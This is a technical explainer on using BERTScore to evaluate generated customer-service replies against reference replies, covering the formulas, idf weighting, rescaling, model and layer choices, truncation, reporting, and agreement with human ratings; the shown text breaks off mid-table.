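# Evaluating generated replies with BERTScore, and when similarity to a reference misleads

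## Comparing a generated reply with a reference reply

BERTScore automatically measures how close a generated text is in meaning to a reference text, which serves as the model answer. A higher score means a closer match. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *BERTScore* for machine translation and image captions, where researchers already scored a system's output against sentences people had written. The measure is named after BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that turns text into lists of numbers. Researchers have since applied BERTScore to other generated text, including replies to customers. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), for example, uses it to compare generated replies to online reviews with the replies people wrote.

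### Why teams score replies automatically

The main reason to score replies automatically is volume. *Solving the Task but Not the Problem* (Braun, 2026) followed a company that brokers energy contracts for consumers and whose support desk received up to 1,200 emails a day. In three measured periods, staff averaged between 2 minutes 25 seconds and 3 minutes 19 seconds per email. At that pace, answering a peak day's emails takes 48 to 66 hours of work. Reading and grading every reply, at a minute each, would add 20 hours.

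Testing adds to the load, since a team that changes its drafting system has to grade the same test emails again. Papineni (2002) wrote in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that human judging of translation software is very expensive and that developers need results constantly. Evaluations have since grown larger. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, ran twelve language models on 36,669 customer-service test cases from banking, which comes to about 440,000 replies. They scored all the replies with automatic measures, including BERTScore. Three people also graded replies, but limited resources meant they covered only eight of the twelve models. Cooray and colleagues acknowledge that automatic measures cannot fully capture the quality of a conversation, but defend them as reproducible and scalable.

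Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2026) describes a tool in the company's customer-service software that can grade every outgoing email, whether an employee wrote it alone or with AI, on qualities such as accuracy, professional communication and adherence to policy. The tool checks each email against written criteria, whereas BERTScore needs a finished reply to compare it with.

### Two texts and a similarity function

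The candidate reply is the generated text. The reference reply, usually written by a person, serves as an example of a good answer to the same email. A similarity function gives the pair a single score, and Zhang and colleagues consider one function better than another when its scores agree more closely with human judgments.

BERTScore takes only the generated reply and the reference reply as input. It doesn't use the customer's email, the account record or the refund policy, so any information about the right answer has to come from the reference.

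This makes the source of the references important. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out that references are expensive to create, and not simple to create for dialogue replies. Freiman (2025), in *Beyond embeddings*, writing for the home-equity company Point, starts from an ideal or "golden" response to each customer email, which a draft should match in meaning but not word for word. Old correspondence is a cheaper source. Kaur, Smiley and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Messaging Platform (AMP)*, describe a system at the bank JPMorgan that processes thousands of emails a day and compares its draft replies with what employees sent. In the early stages, employees often reworded or summarized a draft to suit a client, so a difference between the draft and the sent reply doesn't necessarily mean the draft was wrong. Some references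 are also partly machine-made. Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, scored 2,000 generated answers for a university computing help desk against staff resolutions that a language model had rewritten as instructions to the user.

Even a careful reference is only one of many good answers. Papineni observed that correct translations differ in word choice and word order, so no single gold standard exists. The same is true of emails, and older similarity functions handle this variation poorly.

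### Counting shared words

BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, and ROUGE, a common one for summaries, both count word sequences that two texts have in common. For each sequence length, typically one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. Under the formula given in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), a candidate half as long as its reference keeps only about 37% of its score. ROUGE mostly measures the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.

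Zhang and colleagues give an example of how word overlap can mislead. The reference is "people like foreign cars". A good paraphrase is "consumers prefer imported cars", and a bad candidate is "people like visiting places abroad". The bad candidate shares two of its five words with the reference, and one of its four two-word sequences ("people like"). The paraphrase shares one of its four words, "cars", and no two-word sequence. If BLEU counts sequences of up to two words, the bad candidate gets 0.32 and the paraphrase gets 0, because BLEU takes a geometric mean, which is zero if any term is zero. ROUGE for single words is also higher for the bad candidate, which contains two of the reference's four words, while the paraphrase contains one.

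The effect also appears at scale. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) reports that after paraphrasing with a prompt that kept the overall sentence structure, translation systems' BLEU scores fell to slightly less than half their original value. Their ROUGE scores also fell, but much less.

Counting shared words is useful when exact wording matters, as it does for an amount of money in a billing email. Barezi and colleagues kept ROUGE in their help-desk evaluation because exact wording also matters in commands and error messages. But a team that wants to give credit for accurate paraphrases needs a metric that treats "refunded" and "sent back" as similar.

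### Tokens, contextual embeddings and cosine similarity

A language model first splits text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Common words usually stay whole, but the model splits a word missing from its vocabulary into several smaller pieces that the vocabulary does include. An amount such as $240 might become a dollar sign and a number. Each model has its own splitting rules, so two models can split the same sentence differently.

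The model then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. RoBERTa-large, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, uses 1,024 numbers per token. These vectors are called contextual embeddings because they depend on the surrounding words. The word "charge" gets one vector in "we reversed the charge" and another in "the battery holds its charge", whereas older methods gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared.

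These numbers come out of training. Typically the developers hide a word in a sentence, have the model predict it from the rest, adjust the model, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Words that fit the same gaps tend to end up with similar vectors, which is why "refunded" lands near "reimbursed". (It is also a reason to worry about 240 and 420, which fit the same gaps just as well.)

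BERTScore compares two vectors using cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point the same way. This similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the sum is 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the similarity is exactly 1, because doubling a vector changes its length but not its direction. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore's values fall in a narrower range.

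### One comparison per token or one per text

Two common methods turn vectors into a score for a whole reply, and people often call either one "semantic similarity".

BERTScore compares each token of the candidate with each token of the reference, keeps the best match for every token, and averages those best matches. For a reference of 25 tokens and a candidate of 30, it computes 750 cosine similarities. The other method, sentence-embedding similarity, turns each text into a single vector and compares the two vectors once. Each text can be longer than a sentence, such as an entire email.

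Token matching lets an evaluator see which tokens had no close match and give rare tokens extra weight, an option Zhang and colleagues built into BERTScore. Comparing a single vector per text allows neither. Freiman considered embedding similarity for Point's emails but decided not to rely on it, because the team wanted a score that stays close to human judgment and can be explained, for instance by naming a key point the email left out. BERTScore only partly meets these requirements, because finding a weakly matched token is not the same as identifying a missing fact.

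BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity also give different numbers for the same replies. In the banking test by Cooray and colleagues, SmolLM3-3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B scored almost the same on BERTScore (0.883 and 0.882), but their sentence-embedding similarities were 0.54 and 0.59. If both kinds of score are labeled only "similarity", a reader might think a system with 0.88 is far better than one with 0.59, even though both scores can describe the same replies.

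BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity also pick up different things. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected five language models' answers to 11,528 questions from Reddit. They scored each answer against people's replies to the same question, then shuffled the answers and scored each one against the replies to a different question. Sentence-embedding similarity differed between true and shuffled pairings by about two standard deviations. For BERTScore precision, which averages the best matches of the candidate's tokens, the gap was about 0.8. But BERTScore precision showed larger differences between the five models, up to 0.63 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.1 for sentence-embedding similarity. Most of that 0.63 came from answer length, and correcting for length reduced it to 0.09. Opinion questions on Reddit differ a lot from billing emails, so the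 sizes may not carry over, but a result for one method clearly can't replace a result for the other.

Both BERTScore and sentence-embedding scores still depend partly on word overlap. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, used a regression to estimate how strongly various scores respond to meaning, sentence structure, word forms and word overlap. Every score they tested rose with word overlap, and BERTScore was among the most sensitive. It also responded to sentence structure, which barely affected the sentence-embedding scores.

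### The double charge

In an invented example, a company has charged a customer twice for a subscription. The customer asks when the money will come back and whether the subscription will stay active. An employee's answer is the reference reply, and five candidate replies are compared with it.

| Reply | Text | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | We have refunded the duplicate charge of $240 today. The money will reach your account by Friday, and your subscription stays active. | Answers both questions |
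| A | Today we sent the extra $240 back to you. You should see it no later than Friday, and your plan carries on as before. | Correct, in other words |
| B | We have refunded the duplicate charge of $420 today. The money will reach your account by Friday, and your subscription stays active. | Wrong amount |
| C | We have not refunded the duplicate charge of $240 today. The money will reach your account by Friday, and your subscription stays active. | Denies the refund |
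| D | We can add the duplicate $240 to your account as credit today, ready for your next bill, and your subscription stays active. | Correct, with a different remedy that company policy also allows |
| E | Thank you for getting in touch, and we are sorry about the trouble with your recent charge. We value you as a customer, and our team is always happy to help with questions about your account. | Polite, answers neither question |

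Replies A and D would both serve a customer well. B and C each contain a critical error, meaning one that changes what the recipient is told or promised. B promises $180 too much. C tells the customer that no refund has gone out but promises the money by Friday, which will probably lead to a second email.

Ranking the replies by the words they share with the reference almost reverses the correct order. B differs from the reference in one number and C in one added word, while A replaces most of the wording but keeps the facts. Contextual embeddings are meant to raise the scores of replies like A. They may not lower the scores of B and C, because almost every token in the reference still has a near-perfect match in each of those replies.

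E is a different kind of test. It is on topic, mentions the charge and the account, and resembles plenty of real support mail. Barezi and colleagues note that sentence-embedding similarity separated on-topic answers poorly in their help-desk data, and E requires that separation.

D is difficult to evaluate with any score of this type. Barezi and colleagues note that BERTScore, ROUGE and sentence-embedding similarity all score a correct answer too low when it differs from the recorded one. Their references often recorded what staff had done for a particular user, so a correct answer from the official guides could score low. D has the same problem because the employee chose a refund, and neither text mentions that the policy would have allowed credit.

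## Computing BERTScore step by step

The replies to the double charge are too long to score by hand, so this example uses a shorter pair. The reference reply is "refund arrives Friday" and the candidate reply is "your refund comes Monday", which gets the day wrong. The cosine similarities and word counts are invented, but the formulas are the ones Zhang and colleagues published.

### From two texts to a table of cosines

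The program first splits both texts with the chosen language model's tokenizer. If every word in the example is one token, the reference has three tokens and the candidate four. The tokenizer also adds a special marker before and after each text. These markers have zero weight in the average, but de Langen (2024) notes in *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore* that the original package can still choose a marker as an ordinary token's best match. De Langen's version for the speech toolkit SpeechBrain prevents this by default, and the newer package modern_bert_score deletes the markers before matching. Different programs can therefore give the same pair of texts slightly different scores.

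Repeated spaces in emails affect the score because RoBERTa's tokenizer turns them into extra tokens, and in a plain average an extra space counts as much as the word "refund". In *bert-score 0.3.13*, the notes to their software package, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) recommend reducing every run of spaces to one before scoring.

The program then runs each whole text through the model. Each layer of the model recalculates every token's vector from the vectors of the layer below, mixing in information from the other tokens. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, so it produces 24 successive vectors for "refund". BERTScore keeps the vector from one layer, by default layer 17 for this model.

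Next, the program normalizes the vectors, dividing each by its own length so that all of them have length 1. The bottom of the cosine fraction then becomes 1, which leaves only the sum of products on top. For token $x_i$ in the reference and token $\hat{x}_j$ in the candidate:

$$\cos(x_i,\hat{x}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert}=\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

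The bold letters stand for the tokens' vectors. The program computes this for every pair of tokens. For the example, the (invented) table has three rows and four columns:

| Reference token | your | refund | comes | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| arrives | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Friday | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

"Refund" matches "refund" at 0.95 instead of 1 because the surrounding words differ between the two texts, which makes the two vectors slightly different. "Friday" matches "Monday" at 0.91 because weekdays appear in similar sentences.

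### Precision, recall and F1

Each reference token takes the highest value in its row, and the average of these values is recall. Each candidate token takes the highest value in its column, and the average of those is precision. With $|x|$ and $|\hat{x}|$ for the number of tokens in the reference and the candidate:

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

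In the example, the best matches for the reference tokens are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.91, so recall is 2.76 / 3 = 0.920. The candidate tokens have the same three matches plus 0.55 for "your", so precision is 3.31 / 4 = 0.828. F1 is 0.871.

Low recall means that something in the reference has no close counterpart in the candidate, and low precision means that the candidate contains something the reference lacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. If the candidate were the single word "refund", precision would be 0.95 and recall 0.64, so the ordinary average would be 0.795 and F1 would be 0.765. Precision and recall each did best in some of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who recommend F1 for translation because it did well throughout.

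Now suppose the candidate had the right day, as in "your refund comes Friday", and the cosine between the two Fridays was 0.97. Suppose a third candidate had the wrong day and left out "your".

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| your refund comes Monday | 0.828 | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| your refund comes Friday | 0.843 | 0.940 | 0.889 |
| refund comes Monday | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

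The reply with the wrong day scores highest. Correcting the day raises one cosine by 0.06, which adds 0.015 to precision and 0.020 to recall. Adding the harmless word "your", whose match is only 0.55, lowers precision by more than 0.09. In a real model, dropping "your" would also shift the other words' vectors slightly, which this example ignores. A single wrong token matters even less in a longer reply, because the same 0.06 drop across 30 tokens lowers the average by 0.002.

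### Greedy and optimal matching

BERTScore's matching is "greedy", meaning that it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. In the example, it pairs both "your" and "refund" in the candidate with "refund" in the reference. As a result, if the candidate were "refund refund comes Monday" and the cosines stayed the same, the repeated word would match at 0.95 and precision would rise from 0.828 to 0.928. BLEU prevents this by counting each word sequence in the reference only once.

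Optimal matching is the main alternative. MoverScore, which appeared shortly after BERTScore, gives each text a total weight of 1, divides it among the tokens, and moves the weight of one text onto the other in the way that minimizes the total distance moved. A token already matched to one token then has little weight left to match with a second.

Applied to the invented table, the same idea gives each reference token a weight of 1/3 and each candidate token 1/4. The three good pairs take 1/4 each, which leaves 1/12 on every reference token. All of that remainder has to go to "your", at cosines of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.40. The weighted average similarity is 0.804, compared with 0.819 for the reply with the correct day and 0.920 for the short reply with the wrong day. The wrong reply still scores highest because optimal matching changes which tokens may share a partner, but not how similar "Friday"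 and "Monday" are.

Zhang and colleagues compared how well greedy and optimal matching agreed with human ratings of translations into English from seven languages, using the same BERT model for both. In the simplest setup, greedy F1 agreed best with the raters for six of the seven languages. When both methods also used all of MoverScore's other refinements, greedy F1 agreed best for four. The margins were mostly small, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that optimal matching brought no consistent gain.

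Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*. They reran BERTScore, MoverScore and a third metric, BaryScore, and found that the three performed very similarly with the same underlying model. Changing the model made more difference, which led them to doubt that the more complicated alignments matter much.

Greedy matching is also simple to compute, since the program only has to find the largest number in each row and column. Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 sentence pairs per second on a single graphics card of the time. At that speed, scoring the roughly 440,000 replies in Cooray and colleagues' banking test would take about 38 minutes, though it would take longer in practice because whole replies are longer than the test sentences.

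### Giving rare tokens more weight

A plain average treats "your" and "Friday" as equally important. Idf weighting, short for inverse document frequency, gives more weight to tokens that occur in few of the reference texts. With $M$ reference texts, the weight of a token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}$$

The software adds 1 to both counts, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a candidate contains a token that no reference has:

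$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=\log\frac{M+1}{(\text{number of references containing } w)+1}$$

Recall and precision then become weighted averages of the same best matches:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,\max_j \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)} \qquad P=\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{idf}(\hat{x}_j)\,\max_i \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\sum_j \mathrm{idf}(\hat{x}_j)}$$

Suppose the test set has 999 reference replies. "Your" occurs in 899 of them, "refund" in 399, "arrives" and "comes" in 99 each, and "Friday" and "Monday" in 49 each. Using natural logarithms, the weights are 0.11 for "your", 0.92 for "refund", 2.30 for each verb and 3.00 for each weekday. F1 is now 0.938 for the reply with the correct day, 0.912 for the short reply with the wrong day and 0.909 for the longer one. The correct reply scores highest because "your" has very little weight and the weekday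 has the most.

This seems to support idf weighting for business email, but the result depends on how many references contain each word. At a company that always pays refunds on Fridays, "Friday" would appear in nearly every reference and have almost no weight in recall. Idf weighting also leaves the cosine between the two weekdays at 0.91, so it can only give more weight to the existing difference.

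In the translation tests by Zhang and colleagues, idf weighting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes didn't help at all, but it clearly helped with image captions. They suggest that the effect depends on the type of text and the available test data. The package leaves the weighting off by default because the gains were inconsistent, according to a changelog republished by the software-security company Safety. De Langen's SpeechBrain version turns it on by default, so switching libraries without checking this setting may change the formula.

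Zhang and colleagues also warn in the package notes that idf weights become inaccurate when there are too few references. With a single reference, every token in it has a weight of log(2/2) = 0, so recall is zero divided by zero, and De Langen's code stops with an error. Even with plenty of references, the weights depend on the test set. They are the same for every system tested on that set, so the systems can be compared, but the score of an unchanged reply can change when the team adds other emails to the test.

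### Why raw scores bunch near the top

BERTScore uses only a small part of the range that cosine similarity allows. Scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to Zhang, Kishore and Wu in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post that accompanies the package. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested AI systems that continue stories. Across 32 setups, BERTScore on a scale of 0 to 10 ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, while scores from LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to grade a text against stated criteria, ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

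Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the geometry of the vectors. If all of a model's vectors have a large component in common, they point in roughly the same direction, whatever the tokens mean. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine similarity is 99 / 101 = 0.98. The matching step probably adds to the effect, because it keeps only the highest cosine for each token. Any two English emails also share punctuation and words like "the" and "your", which match closely even when the emails are unrelated.

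Baseline rescaling stretches the scores so that unrelated texts get about 0. The developers take sentences at random from a large collection of web text, pair them up, compute BERTScore for each pair and average the results. The average is the baseline $b$. (The paper describes a million such pairs, the post half a million.) The rescaled score is

$$\hat{F}_1=\frac{F_1-b}{1-b}$$

and the formulas for precision and recall have the same form, each with its own baseline. A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. With a baseline of 0.80, the three F1 scores of 0.871, 0.889 and 0.920 become 0.36, 0.44 and 0.60. The gaps between them are five times as wide, but the order is the same, so the wrong reply still wins. Rescaling makes a score easier to read and has no effect on how well it agrees with human judges.

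You can calculate a model's baseline from any raw score and its rescaled value. In an example from the package notes, RoBERTa-large gives a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83, so two random English sentences score around 0.83 with this model. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* reports that the average score on a set of German-to-English translations falls from 0.9311 to 0.5758 after rescaling.

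The baseline differs by model, layer and language. Zhang and colleagues scored an English-to-German translation system with multilingual BERT and a German-to-English system with a different model. The raw F1 is much higher for the second system, at 0.943 against 0.867, but the rescaled scores are nearly equal, at 0.664 and 0.656. The baseline implied for the German output is about 0.61.

The software rescales F1 directly instead of recomputing it from the rescaled precision and recall, so the rescaled F1 may not equal their harmonic mean. For "your refund comes Monday", rescaled precision is 0.14 and rescaled recall is 0.60. Their harmonic mean is 0.22, but the package would report an F1 of 0.36, though both calculations are legitimate.

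The standard baseline, which comes from random web sentences, is also low for customer service. Two unrelated support emails usually share a greeting, an apology and a sign-off, so they will probably score above it. A team can compute its own baseline by scoring each candidate reply against the reference for a different email, then load it into the package as a custom baseline file.

### Choosing the model and the layer

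Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models and recommend RoBERTa-large for English in the main part of their paper. In the appendix, they prefer a version further trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The package now supports about 130 models, and its developers' notes list a newer one, DeBERTa-xlarge, also trained on MNLI, as the best. But the default for English is still RoBERTa-large. Two teams can therefore both follow the developers' advice and get scores on different scales.

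The argument for DeBERTa is that its scores agree more closely with human ratings of translations. Its training on contradictions might also help it detect an added "not", but the translation ratings don't measure that. RoBERTa-large is smaller, and its scores are on the same scale as those from the package's default settings.

The GitHub user xodn348 (2026), in *fix(bertscore): cap model_max_length to prevent Rust tokenizer OverflowError*, traced a crash in Hugging Face's evaluation library to DeBERTa, whose files don't state a maximum text length. The Transformers library, which loads the model, therefore defaults to a limit of about 10^30, which is too large for the tokenizer to store. The proposed fix sets the limit to 512 tokens.

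To choose a layer, Zhang and colleagues computed F1 with each layer and kept the one whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translated sentences from a 2016 competition.

| Model | Layers | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 12 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 17 |
| RoBERTa-large with MNLI training | 24 | 19 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 7 |

For all the models, agreement dropped markedly in the final layers. A plausible reason is that these layers are specialized for the model's training task, such as guessing a hidden word, and keep less information about which words have similar meanings.

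The layer has to be chosen again for every model. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of every layer of a range of models on speech-recognition transcripts, in which the best layer depended strongly on the model. Encoders, the family BERT belongs to, came close to the best generative models with far fewer parameters, so a team probably doesn't need a huge model to compute BERTScore.

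In practice, people choose the layer in different ways. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) reports scores from layer 40 of DeBERTa-xlarge with MNLI training, because that layer agreed best with the same 2016 translation ratings. For ModernBERT-base, a more recent encoder, *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, uses layer 22, while the ready-made version in modern_bert_score appears to use layer 12, judging by its name. Scores from either layer would count as "BERTScore with ModernBERT".

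None of this tuning used emails, so the layer that is best for single translated sentences may not be best for a three-paragraph answer about a refund. A team with a few hundred human-graded replies could check this with the package's script for tuning the layer.

### Several references for one email

In the double-charge example, a second reference that offers account credit would give reply D a fair comparison.

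Zhang and colleagues score the candidate against each reference separately and keep the highest score, so a reply needs to resemble only one of the good answers. An average would penalize D for not also offering a refund. An extra reference can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a system tested with three references per email has an advantage over one tested with a single reference.

The text-comparison library string2string, which adapts the original package, takes the maximum over the references separately for precision, recall and F1. If one reference gives a precision of 0.828, a recall of 0.920 and an F1 of 0.871, and another gives 0.900, 0.800 and 0.847, the program returns 0.900, 0.920 and 0.871, although no single reference produced all three numbers. The mbrs library instead averages over all the references when it scores a whole test set.

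### Long replies and quoted threads

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including the two markers, which leaves 510 for the text, or very roughly 380 English words. Zhang and colleagues state in the package notes that BERTScore is undefined for longer texts and that the package truncates them. Text beyond the limit doesn't affect the score. If the refund date belongs in the last paragraph of a long reply, it could be wrong or missing without changing the score.

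Most single replies fit within the limit, but email threads often don't. If the quoted history comes above the new reply, the program may cut the reply and score only the history. If the history comes below, the program scores the reply, but the history inflates the score. Suppose a 100-token reply has an average best match of 0.85, and the candidate and reference both end with the same 400 tokens of quoted text, which match at 0.99. The overall average is (85 + 396) / 500 = 0.962. A team should therefore remove quoted messages, and preferably standard signatures and legal notices, before scoring.

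Other libraries may treat long texts differently. Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, which documents a separate implementation, lists the same 512-token limit, but the setting that cuts longer texts is off by default.

For replies that really are long, the usual solution is a model with a higher token limit. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) describes a study that used DeBERTa for short explanations in AI-written reviews of scientific papers, but switched to BART, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, for full reviews. The translation experiments in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) used Longformer, which accepts 4,096 tokens. Longformer had no ready-made baseline, so the researchers had to compute one before rescaling the scores.

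*HOLogicBench* handles texts of any length by splitting them into windows of 8,192 tokens that overlap by 1,024. It divides each overlap in the middle so that every token gets one vector. It then matches tokens across the two complete texts, because the simpler method of scoring window against window would penalize a candidate that gives the same information in a different order.

### What a report must state

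Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish a code that the package prints with each result. For RoBERTa-large with the default settings, it begins "roberta-large_L17_no-idf". The full code records the model, the layer, whether idf weighting was on, the versions of the package and the Transformers library, and whether the scores are rescaled.

The version numbers matter because software updates can change the scores. According to the changelog that Safety republishes, an update to Transformers stopped adding a space at the start of each text for RoBERTa, which lowered BERTScore's agreement with human ratings until the BERTScore package's developers corrected it. The package also offers a faster tokenizer, which gives different scores from the standard one.

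When Chen and colleagues repeated the original translation tests, their figures for BERTScore's agreement with human raters differed from the published ones by at most 0.003. They had less success reproducing the results for MoverScore and BaryScore, which they attributed partly to the lack of such a code and to undocumented text preparation.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues say that they scored German-to-English translations with BERT-base, but the code in the footnote specifies RoBERTa-large, layer 17. The scores fit the footnote, since a raw F1 of 0.9433 and a rescaled F1 of 0.6642 imply a baseline of 0.831, the same as in the package's RoBERTa-large example.

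But the code doesn't show how the team prepared the emails, where the references came from, or how the team averaged the results. There are two ways to average F1, and they can give different scores. If one reply has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7, and another has the two numbers reversed, each has an F1 of 0.788, so the average F1 is 0.788. De Langen's code averages precision and recall first and computes F1 from the averages, which gives 0.800.

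| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | RoBERTa-large, layer 17 |
| Idf weighting | Off; if on, which references supplied the weights |
| Rescaling | Standard baseline, own baseline or none |
| Software | Package, version, Transformers version, tokenizer type |
| Score and averaging | F1 for each reply, then the average over all replies |
| References | One per email, written by support staff; if several, highest score or average |
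| Text preparation | Quoted messages and signatures removed, repeated spaces reduced to one |
| Length | Limit of 510 tokens; number of texts over the limit and what happened to them |

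## How far BERTScore agrees with human judges

People who use BERTScore usually justify it by its agreement with human ratings. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, for example, cites the high correlation that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 as a reason to use it on replies to online reviews. But they measured that correlation on translations and image captions, and it was much higher for whole systems than for single texts.

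### Whole translation systems

The main test used data from WMT18, the 2018 round of a yearly machine-translation competition. It covered 149 systems and 14 language pairs, seven into English and seven from English into the same languages. People had already scored the translations, so Zhang and colleagues could check BERTScore's agreement with them at two levels. At the system level, they compared each system's average BERTScore with its overall human score. At the segment level, they compared the scores of single sentences.

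They measured system-level agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The table shows the results for translation into English, using BERTScore F1. The last two columns give Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings (see below).

| Translated from | Systems | BERTScore, systems | BLEU, systems | BERTScore, sentences | BLEU, sentences |
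|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.404 | 0.233 |
| German | 16 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.397 | 0.285 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.296 | 0.154 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.292 | 0.145 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.264 | 0.178 |

At the system level, BERTScore's correlation with human judgments is near 0.99 for every language except Turkish, but BLEU's is also 0.97 or higher for the same six languages. Turkish has only five systems, and its correlation varies greatly with small changes to the formula, from 0.054 for recall to 0.499 for F1 and 0.826 for F1 with idf weighting.

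A single bad system can also bring the correlation close to 1, even when the metric misranks the others. Suppose people rate five systems at 73, 72, 71, 70 and 40, and a metric gives them 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.80. The metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.95 because both sets of scores place the bad system far below the rest. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the metric can help you choose between two good systems.

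Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to such a choice. For each language pair, they built 10,000 artificial systems by taking each sentence from a randomly chosen real system. They drew 100 of these at a time and checked whether the one with the highest BERTScore also had the best human score. It did in 82% of draws for German into English, 50% for Finnish and 17.5% for Czech. Picking at random would succeed 1% of the time, and many of the artificial systems must be nearly equal in quality because they mix the same few real ones. BLEU did only slightly worse, at 80%, 46% and 13%.

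### Single sentences and Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. Take every possible pair of items, and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). Then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If people rank four drafts 1, 2, 3, 4 and BERTScore ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

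If there are no ties, the share of pairs that BERTScore and people put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. For Czech into English, a tau of 0.404 therefore means that they agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 62% for BLEU and the 50% expected by chance. For German into English, BERTScore agreed with people on 78% of pairs and BLEU on 71%, and for Chinese into English, the shares were 63% and 59%. BERTScore did better on translations out of English, where tau ranged from 0.364 for Chinese to 0.728 for German, or 68% to 86% of pairs.

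These percentages probably overstate slightly how often both metrics agree with human judges. The WMT18 organizers compared translations of the same sentence and kept only pairs whose human scores differed by at least 25 points out of 100. This excluded pairs that people found about equally good, which are the hardest to rank.

BERTScore clearly beat BLEU on single sentences, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for looking at specific examples. But 70% agreement is still low for a decision about one email. If the rate for Czech sentences also holds for emails, BERTScore would give the worse draft the higher score in about 30 of 100 pairs.

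The same metric can be much better at comparing systems than single replies because averaging cancels errors. As an invented example, suppose system X's replies score 0.01 higher than system Y's on average, and the difference on a single email has a standard deviation of 0.04. On one email, X scores higher about 60% of the time. Over 100 emails, the standard deviation of the average difference is only 0.004, so X scores higher more than 99% of the time.

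However, averaging only cancels errors that vary from one reply to the next. If one system consistently matches the style of the reference replies and the other doesn't, it keeps its BERTScore advantage however many emails the team adds.

### Captions, where recall did best

The other original test used 12 systems that captioned photographs in a 2015 competition. Each photograph had about five reference captions. Each system's human score was the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a caption written by a person.

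| Score | Correlation with human judgment |
|---|---|
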